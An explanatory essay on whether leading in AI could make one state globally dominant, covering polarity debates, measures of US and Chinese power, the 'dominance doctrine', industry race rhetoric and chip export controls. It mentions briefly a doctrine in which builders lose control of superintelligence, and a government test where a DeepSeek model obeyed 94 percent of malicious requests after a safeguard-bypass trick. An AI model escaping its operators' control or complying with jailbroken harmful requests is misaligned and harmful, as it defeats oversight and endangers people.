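# Artificial intelligence and global dominance: could a lead in AI produce a unipolar world?

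## What is a unipolar order, and is the world multipolar today?

A unipolar order is an international system in which only one state has top-rank power. The number of such states is the system's polarity, so a system with two is bipolar and one with three or more is multipolar. Historically, the international system has usually been multipolar. It was bipolar during the Cold War between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the Soviet collapse in 1991 left the United States as the only top-rank power. Some governments and AI companies expect that whoever leads in artificial intelligence will lead the world. If they are right, AI could concentrate power in a single country, most likely the United States or China.

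How plausible that is depends partly on what "leading the world" means and partly on how far the world is from unipolarity today. Scholars disagree about the second point more than a newcomer might expect.

### Resources, leadership and control

*Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, 2009) gives a standard definition. A pole is a state that commands an especially large share of the resources states use to get their way, and that also excels in every component of power: population and territory, natural resources, economy, armed forces and competent institutions. Qatar is very rich per head but doesn't qualify, because with some 300,000 citizens it could never field a large army. A system is unipolar when one state's overall share puts it unambiguously in a class by itself. Because the scale is relative, a country can stop being the only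 pole without getting weaker if another one grows. On this definition, most scholars count four or more poles before 1945, two by about 1950 and one by the 1990s.

Scholars count great powers because they think the number affects how states behave. According to the oldest idea, the balance of power, states respond to concentrated power by balancing, which means building arms or alliances against the strongest state. If so, a unipolar order should provoke balancing that ends it. No great counter-alliance formed against the United States after 1991, and scholars still argue over whether that refutes the theory or balancing was late or took subtler forms.

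Polarity describes the resources states hold, while hegemony is a political relationship in which one state sets the main rules that others follow. Prospect's *After America* gives two global examples, Britain from the 1830s to the early twentieth century and the United States from the 1940s to the early twenty-first. Each ran a trading system based on its own currency and commercial law, kept the seas open with its navy, and held its tariffs low even where other states set theirs high. Doing this took resources, but a state can lose its leadership while it still has them. Singapore's president, Tharman, thinks this is happening now. In *Will the world ever get to a multipolar order?*, he describes a United States that is still first in military, economic and technological power while its influence and legitimacy wane.

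A state can have the largest share of resources and lead in setting the rules without having control that rivals cannot resist. Iraq, Serbia and North Korea all defied the United States when its lead was at its widest. A world in which no state could do that would be new. People arguing about AI often treat a bigger economy, leadership and irresistible control as the same thing, but evidence that AI could produce the first is only weak evidence that it could produce the other two.

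### The vocabulary of AI and power

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all such tasks. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves AI so fast that its capabilities rise sharply within months or less. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position.

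Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, show how these ideas fit together in what they call the dominance doctrine. In this scenario, AI systems become able to do most of the work of AI research, so progress no longer depends on the pace of human researchers. Shortages of chips or energy may slow things down, but AI could ease those too, for instance by designing better chips. A rival following the same path six months behind the leading country would stay six months behind, but the gap in capability would grow as progress sped up, so believers in the doctrine treat even a short lead as potentially decisive. The leader then uses its AI to develop weapons, including missile defenses good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and huge coordinated drone swarms. Finally, it forces every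 other AI program to stop, by threat or by attack, and its lead becomes permanent.

Each step is open to challenge. The doctrine also assumes that the operators of a superintelligence could control it. People who doubt this expect that no state would win such a race.

A decisive strategic advantage requires far more power than unipolarity does. Almost every scholar considers the United States to have been the only pole in 1995, yet it could not have attacked Russia without risking nuclear retaliation. Similarly, AI might raise one country's share of world output enough to make the system unipolar but still leave its rivals able to defend themselves.

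### Why the measures disagree

Scholars cannot observe power directly, so they measure resources that should produce it. One influential measure, the Composite Index of National Capability, combines six indicators of population, economy and military strength. Lind (2024), a political scientist at Dartmouth College, notes that it has aged badly. The index gives heavy weight to size, so it shows the Soviet Union overtaking the United States in the 1970s, just as Soviet technology was falling behind, and India as the world's third most powerful country in 2007.

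Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year, is the more common choice, but the comparison depends on how currencies are converted. Lind puts China's economy at 130 percent of the American one using purchasing power parity, which corrects for China's lower prices. At market exchange rates, the figure is much lower. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute reports each country's military spending both in dollars and as a share of GDP, and the figures in SIPRI (2026) imply a 2025 GDP of about $31 trillion for the United States and $20 trillion for China, or 64 percent of the American level. That ratio was about 20 percent in 2006, but it has not kept climbing. Eurasia Group's *Bipolarity is Back* put it at 71 percent in 2020, with the International Monetary Fund forecasting a further rise.

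Michael Beckley, another political scientist, objects to raw GDP because a large population consumes much of what it produces and costs a great deal to govern. He instead multiplies GDP by GDP per person, which lowers Lind's figure for China from 130 percent to 36 percent. The lower figure still depends on the price correction. Beckley's measure equals GDP squared divided by population, and China has roughly four times as many people as the United States, so at market exchange rates its score would be only about 10 percent. Four defensible calculations therefore put China's economy anywhere from a tenth of American strength to well above it.

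Lind addresses this problem by asking how strong great powers have usually been. She took an agreed list of the great powers from 1820 to 1990, compared each with the leading state decade by decade, and treated the middle half of the results as the normal range.

| Measure (percent of the leading state) | China, in Lind's data | Normal range of past great powers | Median | Soviet Union at its peak |
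|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, corrected for prices | 130 | 17–45 | 27 | 44 |
| GDP × GDP per person | 36 | 8–28 | 15 | 16 |
| Military spending | 32 | 23–105 | 48 | 100 |

The typical great power had about a quarter of the leader's output and still competed with it, so China does not need to have caught up with the leader to qualify as a great power. Even the composite score of 10 percent would fall within the normal range for great powers, although this comparison is rough because Lind's thresholds come from price-corrected data.

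Military spending is easier to compare, but the figures have their own distortions. SIPRI reports that the United States spent $954 billion in 2025, a third of the world total, while China spent an estimated $336 billion and Russia an estimated $190 billion. The American figure was 2.8 times the Chinese one, down from 3.2 times a year earlier. The gap narrowed partly because SIPRI counts military aid as the donor's spending, and Washington approved no new military aid for Ukraine in 2025. Congress has approved more than $1 trillion for 2026, according to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's *SIPRI global military spending rise continues*. Lind adds that dollar figures understate China's effort, because Beijing pays its soldiers in its own currency and at Chinese wages.

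Alliances and technology are even harder to measure. NATO members account for 55 percent of world military spending, and adding Japan, South Korea and Australia brings the total to about 60 percent. But it is unclear whether the forces of America's allies should count as American power, since allies can refuse to help, as several did over Iraq. The comparison in technology depends largely on the measure used. The United States is far ahead in income from past inventions, but China does much better on measures of current research than it does on income.

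### One pole, two or many?

The best-known argument that the world is still unipolar is "The Myth of Multipolarity", a 2023 *Foreign Affairs* essay by Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth of Dartmouth College. They accept that the American lead has shrunk since the 1990s and call the result "partial unipolarity". But they think GDP overstates China's power, both because China's official statistics are unreliable and because countries can no longer quickly turn economic output into military strength. Before 1914 Germany could build a fleet to rival Britain's in a few years, but modern weapons are so complex that closing the gap with the United States would take decades.

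They therefore look at other evidence, starting with 13 kinds of military system that let a state control the air, the open sea and space, such as nuclear submarines and heavy transport planes. China had less than a fifth of the American quantity in eight of them. American firms took 53 percent of worldwide profits in high-technology industries, while Chinese firms took 6 percent. The United States earned $125 billion a year from licensing its technology, and China earned almost $12 billion. Their last argument is that other states are not balancing against Washington as poles normally balance against each other.

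These numbers are several years old, and licensing income reflects even earlier inventions. China's licensing income was under $1 billion as recently as 2014. Shifrinson (2023), in *The Long Unipolar Moment?*, raised a more basic objection to the standard, which is that poles have never needed to be equals. Austria-Hungary, imperial Japan and the Soviet Union were all much weaker than the strongest state of their time, but historians count them as poles because they could influence other leading states' calculations in peacetime and make a good showing against them in war. He also sees balancing already under way, for example in American efforts to enlist India and Japan against China.

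Brooks and Wohlforth replied that Shifrinson's standard would make almost every state a pole. By that standard, Ukraine would qualify because it has made a good showing in a war against a great power. The term "multipolar" explains nothing if it applies to every period.

Both sides have a point, and Lind's thresholds partly accommodate both by admitting China but excluding nearly every other country. *The Multipolar Mirage* (Lind, 2025) concludes that the world is bipolar and that China is already stronger than the Soviet Union ever was, except in military spending. The Soviets matched the American military budget by spending as much as 14 percent of their economy on defense. China spends under 2 percent, a share that has barely changed in a decade. This could mean that China has hardly begun to balance against the United States, which would support Brooks and Wohlforth, or that it has a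 large reserve to draw on, which would support Lind.

Russia is harder to classify. Lind does not count it as a great power, partly because she thinks a true great power would have defeated Ukraine. Russian military spending in 2025 was about 20 percent of the American level, just short of her lower limit of 23 percent. However, she set that limit so that a quarter of her historical observations also fall below it. Her method separates the United States and China from everyone else quite clearly, but it is less good at showing that a country just below the limit is not a great power.

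People who call the world multipolar usually point to the middle powers. Emma Ashford and Evan Cooper, in the Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* (2023), describe "unbalanced multipolarity", with two states at the top and many capable middle powers that superpowers can no longer direct. By Lind's own figures, middle powers produced about 15 percent of world output in 1990 and 30 percent in 2022, and their share of military spending also doubled. Ashford and Cooper also cite a rule used in some quantitative studies, under which a system is unipolar if one state holds half of all power resources, bipolar if two hold half between them, and otherwise multipolar. The United States and China together account for about 45 percent of military spending and 44 percent of output, so by this rule the world is narrowly multipolar. But the rule is too strict to settle the question, because it would not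 have classed the world as unipolar in 2006, when hardly anyone doubted that it was. Ikenberry and colleagues put the American share that year at 46 percent of military spending and 27.5 percent of output.

Other advocates of multipolarity change what they count. Anne-Marie Slaughter, writing alongside Shifrinson, wants to count the European Union as a pole, since its economy was nearly as large as China's in 2023. Brooks and Wohlforth reply that the EU cannot act as one because its members decide on war and defense for themselves. This objection is strong, and it has little to do with how much Europe spends. European NATO members spent $559 billion on their armed forces in 2025, far more than China. Bilahari Kausikan, a former head of Singapore's foreign ministry, goes further and treats multipolarity as a matter of how much freedom of choice countries believe they have. This describes real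 behavior, such as India buying Russian oil while cooperating with Washington on security. But it concerns influence, so one could accept all of it and still agree with Brooks and Wohlforth about resources.

Politicians are also divided. Vladimir Putin and Narendra Modi have long spoken of a multipolar world. More surprisingly, so has the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, who said in 2025 that unipolarity had been an "anomaly". Ashford recalls in *America Can't Escape the Multipolar Order* (Foreign Affairs, 2025) that when she reads his remark aloud without naming him, audiences guess Putin or Xi Jinping. President Trump has presented his meetings with Xi as a "G2", and *Power of two, shadow of three, an order in flux* (The New Indian Express, 2026) compares that idea with a "G3" that includes Russia. Tan saw Xi's state visit to Washington in September in similar terms in *A bipolar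 world is taking shape* (2026). Three weeks after the visit, at a forum in Beijing, Yu Tiejun of Peking University described a move toward multipolarity in which the United States remains the most powerful country (*'Grow together, or sink together'*, Global Times, 2026).

Scholars disagree less about the facts than their labels suggest. The United States accounts for roughly 27 percent of world output, about the same as in 2006, while China's share has risen from 5.5 percent to about 17 percent. Nearly everyone accepts that the United States is first, that China is second and closer than it was, and that the third-ranked state is far behind. Even Brooks and Wohlforth, in an earlier article, put China "in a class by itself" and called unipolarity an inadequate concept for tracking changes since 1991. If polarity means resources, as its inventors intended, the world seems best described as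 having two unequal poles. But this is a judgment about how strong a state must be to count as a pole, and Ashford, who sets the threshold differently, still calls the case for bipolarity very plausible.

### Why AI looks bipolar all the same

The balance of power in AI is less disputed. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* says the AI world is currently bipolar: in 2024 the United States produced 40 notable models, China 15 and Europe three, and the United States and China together hold about 90 percent of the computing power in large AI clusters. Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* (2026) refers to a "global multipolar order" but says the AI world is becoming more bipolar. Companies spent an estimated $471 billion on AI in the United States from 2013 to 2024, compared with $119 billion in China and $28 billion in Britain, which ranked third.

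The world can be multipolar overall even if only a few countries can lead in AI. Different states hold different sources of power: Russia has its nuclear arsenal, Saudi Arabia its oil, and the EU its market and the regulations that go with it. Building the most advanced AI takes enormous amounts of capital, energy, chips and skilled people, all at once and under one direction, and few countries have all of these. In *The New Bipolar World of AI*, Tugendhat and Ahlberg set an even stricter test. They consider a country sovereign in AI only if it can design, train, run and secure advanced systems for national defense without anyone's permission, and they see two countries dominating that field.

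The implications of bipolarity in AI for world politics are much less clear. Al Majalla offers two opposite precedents. Britain and Germany ran a two-sided race in battleships before 1914, but the international system stayed multipolar. During the Cold War, France, Britain, China and others built their own nuclear weapons, but the world stayed bipolar. The outcome for AI depends largely on whether inventing the best AI matters more than using it well. Middle powers, which have real resources but cannot compete at the AI frontier alone, hope that diffusion, the spread of AI through their economies, will matter at least as much as invention. If it does, the two countries that lead in building models would not necessarily gain a similar lead in power. But if AI begins to improve itself quickly, Segal expects the followers may never catch up.

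The common phrase about AI moving the world "from multipolar to unipolar" assumes that the world is multipolar today, which of these views only Ashford's supports. On Brooks and Wohlforth's view, an American lead in AI would prolong a unipolar order that never quite ended, and only a Chinese lead would overturn it. On Lind's count, one superpower would have to get so far ahead that the other no longer ranked as a great power. That would take a very large lead, because the bar for being a great power has been low.

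## Who believes that leading in AI means leading the world?

Anyone who expects AI to put one state far above all the others is relying on an argument with several steps, even if they state only the conclusion. Written out in full, it has five premises:

1. One state gets ahead of all the others in AI.
2. That state uses its AI to do AI research, so its lead widens.
3. The lead in AI becomes a lead in economic and military power.
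4. Rivals cannot stop this, whether by copying the technology, sabotaging it, going to war or relying on their nuclear weapons.
5. The leading state keeps its position.

The argument needs all five premises to be true. If someone thought each was 80 percent likely, given the ones before it, the conclusion would have a probability of only about 33 percent.

Many people who talk about an AI race claim much less than this. A government might think only that the country with the best AI will grow faster, field better weapons and write the technical standards that others use. That view requires only mild versions of premises 1 and 3, and no intelligence explosion. Speakers tend to use the same words for both claims, usually "dominance" or "winning", so it helps to find out what each speaker thinks the leading country would gain.

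### Where the argument came from

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, since designing machines is itself an intellectual task. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the effect on the balance of power would depend on speed. If AI went from roughly human ability to superintelligence in days or weeks, the first project to get there would probably finish before a second had begun the transition, and could gain a decisive strategic advantage. If the transition took decades, several projects would probably be going through it at the same time. Bostrom called one possible outcome a "singleton", a world with a single decision-maker at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy.

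Bostrom wrote mainly about projects, but Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to countries in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published in June 2024. Amadori and colleagues quote it at length as a source for the dominance doctrine. Aschenbrenner thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" and a lead of a few months potentially decisive. He did not think nuclear weapons would protect the loser, because robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. Once an American victory was certain, he wanted Washington to offer Beijing a deal rather than try to conquer China. The deal would include a promise of noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for limits on the spread of superintelligence.

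Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expressed a similar hope in the same year. In his essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he imagined democracies turning their superiority in AI into a lasting advantage, an "eternal 1991". The United States became the only pole in 1991, so the phrase comes close to describing permanent unipolarity. But Amodei had in mind a coalition rather than a single country. Its members would build AI quickly and keep advanced chips from their rivals. They would then offer authoritarian states a share of the economic benefits if they became liberal democracies, and those that refused would face a superior military. Such a coalition would be a single pole only if its members kept acting together.

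Amadori and colleagues contrast the dominance doctrine with two other views. Believers in the "extinction doctrine" also expect very fast progress, but they think the builders of a superintelligence would lose control of it. Under the "replacement doctrine", AI takes over much of people's work without giving anyone the means to overpower everyone else. The classification is based on experts' public statements, and many experts hedge between the three. Even the writers placed in the dominance camp do not confidently predict an American victory. Aschenbrenner, for example, expected China to be a formidable opponent. These writers think the US must try to win because losing would be so bad, and a person can sincerely hold that view while thinking the whole chain of premises fairly unlikely.

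One forecast from this school is old enough to check. In an early pitch to investors, Anthropic said that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterward. In May 2026 it estimated that American systems were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Anthropic attributes the narrow gap to distillation (training models on a stronger model's outputs), smuggled chips and Chinese use of data centers abroad. It may be right about the causes, but premise 4 implies that rivals should not be able to catch up in these ways.

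### What governments have said

Vladimir Putin made the bluntest statement of this belief by any head of state when he told Russian students in September 2017 that whoever became the leader in AI would rule the world. He added that he would not want anyone to have a monopoly. Russia has never been close to leading in AI, so his remark is better evidence of what he thought AI could do than of any Russian plan.

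China's State Council, the country's cabinet, had published its New Generation AI Development Plan two months earlier. The plan's main goal was for China to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That goal concerned the technology and the industries that use it, which is different from using AI to lead the world. Many Americans nevertheless took it as a challenge. In a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a contest at least as consequential as the space race.

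In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, came close to the full dominance argument when it recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the recommendation as a sign that the idea of a race had taken hold. The comparison with the atomic bomb implies that AGI is a single thing that a country either has or lacks, and that getting it first is a matter of national survival.

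The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 uses more dramatic language but makes a more modest argument. Homeland Security Newswire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real* quotes its first line: "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in [AI]." The plan's next line says that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. That amounts to hegemony plus a larger share of the world's resources, and it requires neither an intelligence explosion nor the ability to disarm China. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, similarly defined winning as a world that runs on American technology and not on China's.

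Vice President JD Vance warned that pausing AI development for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said that a country behind China in AI would fall behind in everything, including its economy, armed forces, science and education. In January 2025, after the Chinese startup DeepSeek released a model that seemed to rival American ones, he told the Senate that people were calling the release AI's "Sputnik moment". Liu and Widder (2026) object in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* that the preoccupation with who is winning leaves more basic questions unasked.

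President Trump has not said what the winner of the AI race would win. In his speech to the UN General Assembly on September 22, 2026, he announced that American government documents would now call AI "super intelligence", and then said that whoever wins it, wins. RedState's *Trump* (2026) has him starting with "whoever wins AI" and correcting himself to the new name, while *Trump tells the UN that AI is now 'super intelligence'* (Stan, 2026) gives the line as "whoever wins super intelligence wins". *The New York Times* had already quoted the slogan on September 14. According to Reuters' *Trump at UN* (2026), he also claimed a large lead over China and refused to "stifle growth" of something he said would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. But the Industrial Revolution made Britain the leading power for decades without letting it disarm its rivals, so his comparison fits the modest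 claim better than the strong one.

Some who think AI will change the distribution of power don't expect it to concentrate power. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes middle powers, and technology companies committed to open markets, that see AI as the path to a multipolar world.

### Does Beijing share the belief?

*Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses four ways of interpreting developments in China to judge whether and how far the country is pursuing AGI. It finds that no single interpretation is enough and that China's approach is a messy, still-developing mix of all four. AGI is rising among Beijing's AI priorities, but it is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is for Silicon Valley, and CNAS thinks it might never be.

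The evidence on China's aims is mixed. In April 2026 Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers do not have AGI as their goal, and described a "full-stack" approach that runs from chips to applications (Chan, 2026). The most detailed Chinese blueprint, the AI+ Initiative of August 2025, focuses on using AI across industries. It mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests wide application more than a threshold to cross.

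The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* takes the opposite position, based partly on the same initiative. According to the paper, Beijing has tied the most advanced models to industrial upgrading, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035, believes that pursuing AGI and spreading useful applications reinforce each other, and also sees AGI as a source of international power. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. China's five-year plan, released in March 2026, promises to "explore development paths" for AGI, which goes further than the government's earlier silence on the subject but falls well short of a crash program.

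Both camps can find support in the documents, so how China uses its money and chips is more informative. A state racing to AGI would need to pool its scarce computing power, and Beijing has made no concerted move to do so. Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion, including from its public offering, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* concludes that Chinese companies are playing a different game from American ones.

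These comparisons are weak evidence of what people in China believe, because the country has fewer advanced chips and less capital for AI. Its companies would spend less than American ones even if they fully agreed with Aschenbrenner. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that spreading AI widely suits China's strengths, which include a strong industrial base and plenty of data from particular sectors. A government could choose that strategy because it doubts the importance of AGI, or because it lacks the chips and capital to pursue AGI. If the reason is a lack of resources, China's priorities could change quickly once it had more chips.

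Several leading Chinese researchers doubt that ever-larger language models will produce AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a Beijing institute devoted to general AI, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think a true AGI would need a body that can act in the physical world. To someone with that view, an American lead in language models seems less threatening, and robotics seems a more sensible investment.

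China's leaders still seem to think AI matters for power. The People's Liberation Army regards the use of AI throughout its forces as a way to catch up with the American military and eventually pass it. Beijing therefore seems to accept a mild version of premise 3, but evidence that it accepts premise 2, on which the idea of a decisive first mover depends, is much harder to find.

### Who promotes the belief?

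In the United States, much of the talk of an AI race comes from companies that stand to gain from it. *When the chips are down* (April 2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how the technology industry has used the story of a race with China, and which policies it has promoted that way. One of the four also drew on the paper for an article in Transformer, an AI policy publication that Hashim edits. The examples run from 2017 to the present, and over that time the industry's requests have changed more than the story it tells to support them.

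| Year | Speaker | What the race with China was a reason for |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI | Billions of dollars in government funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook | Lighter rules on technologies such as facial recognition |
| 2021 | National Security Commission on AI, under the former Google chief Eric Schmidt | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment |
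| 2024 | A campaign with money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | Defeating a California bill that would have required safety tests |
| 2025 | OpenAI | Faster data center construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules |

Altman told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. In notes for his 2018 Senate testimony, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Zuckerberg called American technology companies a "key asset for America" and warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese firms. He made a similar argument in August 2026, when he called for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

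The rewards for promoting this view have been large. Palantir, which sells software to armed forces, won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion while it was urging more military spending on AI. Scale AI won a Pentagon contract worth $249 million. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after publishing his essays, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in chips, energy and data centers. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the merging of economic and security goals a critical asset for American AI firms because it brings them patronage from their own government and perhaps others.

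Companies also pay to spread the message. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz, has raised over $100 million. A linked group offered social media influencers about $5,000 per video to present China's progress in AI as a threat, according to a *Wired* investigation recounted in *From dark money campaigns to official narratives*. That account appeared in *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party, which has an interest in persuading Americans that the threat is invented.

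Companies cite the same goal, American leadership in AI, to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants stricter limits on selling chips to China so that America can stay ahead. Nvidia, which makes the chips, calls such limits "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each position suits the company that holds it, since stricter limits would reduce Nvidia's sales and leave Anthropic with weaker competitors.

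As a history of what companies argued, the study cannot show how much they changed policy, because officials may have reached the same views by themselves. The Transformer article itself describes Biden officials who became seriously worried about AGI after the release of ChatGPT, and whose thinking drew heavily on researchers and foundations concerned about catastrophic risk. It also discloses that Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, financed some of the organizations in the story under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an outside account of the same shift, reports that officials who had worried in 2021 and 2022 about anyone misusing AI came to worry about China reaching AGI first and gaining "unspecified advantages".

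### Two companies' accounts

Anthropic set out its position in *2028* (May 2026), which describes two possible versions of the year 2028, by which time the company expects AI to be transforming the economy. In one, Washington has closed the gaps in its chip controls and stopped Chinese labs from distilling American models. American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead and moving further ahead. The lead attracts allies, customers and scientists, who help to extend it. In the other, the gaps remain open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster at home and selling cheap, good-enough systems abroad, particularly in poorer countries.

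The company says the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and it divides the competition into four fronts: model quality, adoption at home, distribution around the world, and each country's political stability during the economic transition. It ranks model quality first but admits that a country with worse models could make up for them through better adoption and distribution.

Anthropic is more definite about premise 2. It argues that more computing power lets a lab run more experiments, which produce better algorithms, and that AI models do a growing share of this work, so an advantage in computing compounds into a durable lead. Its position on premise 5 is less clear. It describes an ongoing contest, which implies no permanent winner, but it also writes of locking in a lead and of a self-reinforcing cycle. In its favorable scenario, democracies achieve hegemony in the sense that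 they write the rules for AI and gain leverage over Beijing, but it does not describe the United States disarming anyone.

Anthropic also argues that developers in a close race will be tempted to skip safety precautions. It cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. This supports the view that it matters who leads, but it does not show how much power the leader would have.

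*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI published three months earlier, treats most of these matters as unsettled. It reports interviews with senior figures in national security and experts on AI and the economy, none of whom was confident they could predict how AI would affect international security. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, said decision-makers were torn between claims that AI would end the human race and claims that it couldn't add four-digit numbers. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, thought the effect on the armed forces would depend mostly on how well they absorbed the technology. He compared an unprepared military to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut. Pat Fitch, deputy director of the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, was closer to the dominance argument. He said the most important thing was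 to get there first, and that a country that quietly used AI to put fusion energy on the grid could "own the economy of the world".

These quotations come from selected people, so they cannot show which view is more common among officials. The paper's account of what the disagreement depends on is more useful. If AI improves smoothly as developers add resources, a country slightly behind will have slightly worse AI, and its position is tolerable. If capabilities jump at certain thresholds, a small lead could be decisive. AI could also be "spiky", meaning extraordinary in a few areas, such as hacking, and ordinary elsewhere. Pruet and colleagues also ask whether a country with ten times its rival's computing power would make discoveries decisively faster, and note that such a country could waste its advantage by investing in the wrong kind of AI.

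To show why the answers matter, they imagine that AI speeds up progress in submarine detection tenfold from 2030. A decade of research would then produce a century's worth of advances before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines had made its first deployment. They offer this as an illustration, not a forecast.

OpenAI's lobbyists express much less doubt than its researchers. The company's 2025 comments on the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal. The researchers' paper is the better guide to how likely AI is to produce a dominant state.

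### An interested speaker can still be right

These interests explain why companies repeat the claim, but they don't show whether it is true. British arms makers profited from warning about the German navy before 1914, and the German navy was real. American politicians and contractors also gained from warnings of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union in the late 1950s, although no such gap existed.

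An interest does affect how much someone's word counts as evidence. If a company would say that America must beat China whether or not the outcome mattered, its saying so should not change a listener's opinion. The listener has to look at the company's reasons instead. For example, Anthropic's claim that a computing advantage compounds is about how AI research works, and outsiders can test it without trusting Anthropic.

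The belief also has supporters with no obvious stake in it. Bostrom made his argument eight years before ChatGPT was released. People who expect superintelligence to end in human extinction want to stop the race, but they mostly agree with the dominance school about how fast AI could improve. Rendall and colleagues think racing is profoundly dangerous, but they accept that a state with superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage. *When the chips are down* grants that some advocates of the race are true believers with legitimate concerns.

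### Budgets and accepted risks

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, about 2 percent of American GDP. Spending is better evidence of belief than speeches, and this much spending shows that the companies think AI will be extremely valuable. It does not show whether they expect AI to reshape world politics, because a company would make the same investment if it expected only large profits in an ordinary market.

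Government budgets used to give little sign that officials believed leading in AI meant leading the world. The Pentagon's request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, which was still only roughly 0.2 percent of American military spending. Yet senior officials in the administration at the time told reporters that every move aimed to keep China from winning in AI. The request may have been small partly because private companies were already paying for the research. The controls on chip exports that began in 2022 are stronger evidence of what officials believed, because the administration accepted lost sales for American firms and Chinese anger to slow China down.

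The Trump administration is divided. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Someone with that view can still want American technology to dominate world markets, but does not accept the full argument that a lead in AI would bring global dominance.

Willingness to take risks is harder to interpret. Trump has refused to hold AI back, but he has also called the warnings about its safety a hoax, so he may not think he is taking a risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's position is more revealing because he has acknowledged the danger. When he ordered the military to adopt AI quickly, he said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what people want. His willingness to accept that danger for the sake of speed suggests that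 he really thinks the race could decide who wins a war.

It is unclear whether China's leaders believe that leading in AI means leading the world. At a CNAS event in 2025, Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked why AI had not already done more to destabilize relations between the United States and China. He said that if he were Xi Jinping and listening to the American labs, he would find even a slim American lead "nearly intolerable". Rinehart (2025), in *China's AI Strategy*, reports that the question went largely unanswered and takes it as a sign of how differently Washington and Beijing think about AI. Xi may not believe the labs, or he may believe them but expect China to catch up. He may also think he can do little about the American lead without making matters worse.

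## How does the belief shape American and Chinese strategy?

A government should keep AI technology from its rivals if it expects the leader in AI to overpower everyone else, but should sell it as widely as it can, perhaps even to those rivals, if it expects the leader to gain only larger markets and more say over the rules. American policy since 2022 has followed both lines of reasoning, which helps explain why the US government has so often changed its position on selling chips to China.

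### Keeping chips from China

The United States had long used export controls, which limit what companies may sell abroad, to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain key technologies. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, abandoned that goal in September 2022. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said this "sliding scale" approach no longer suited the times and that the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

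A country that wants a two-generation lead can stop tightening restrictions once it has one, but a country that wants the largest possible lead never reaches a point where it can stop. A state that saw AI as one useful technology among many would have little reason to pursue the largest possible lead.

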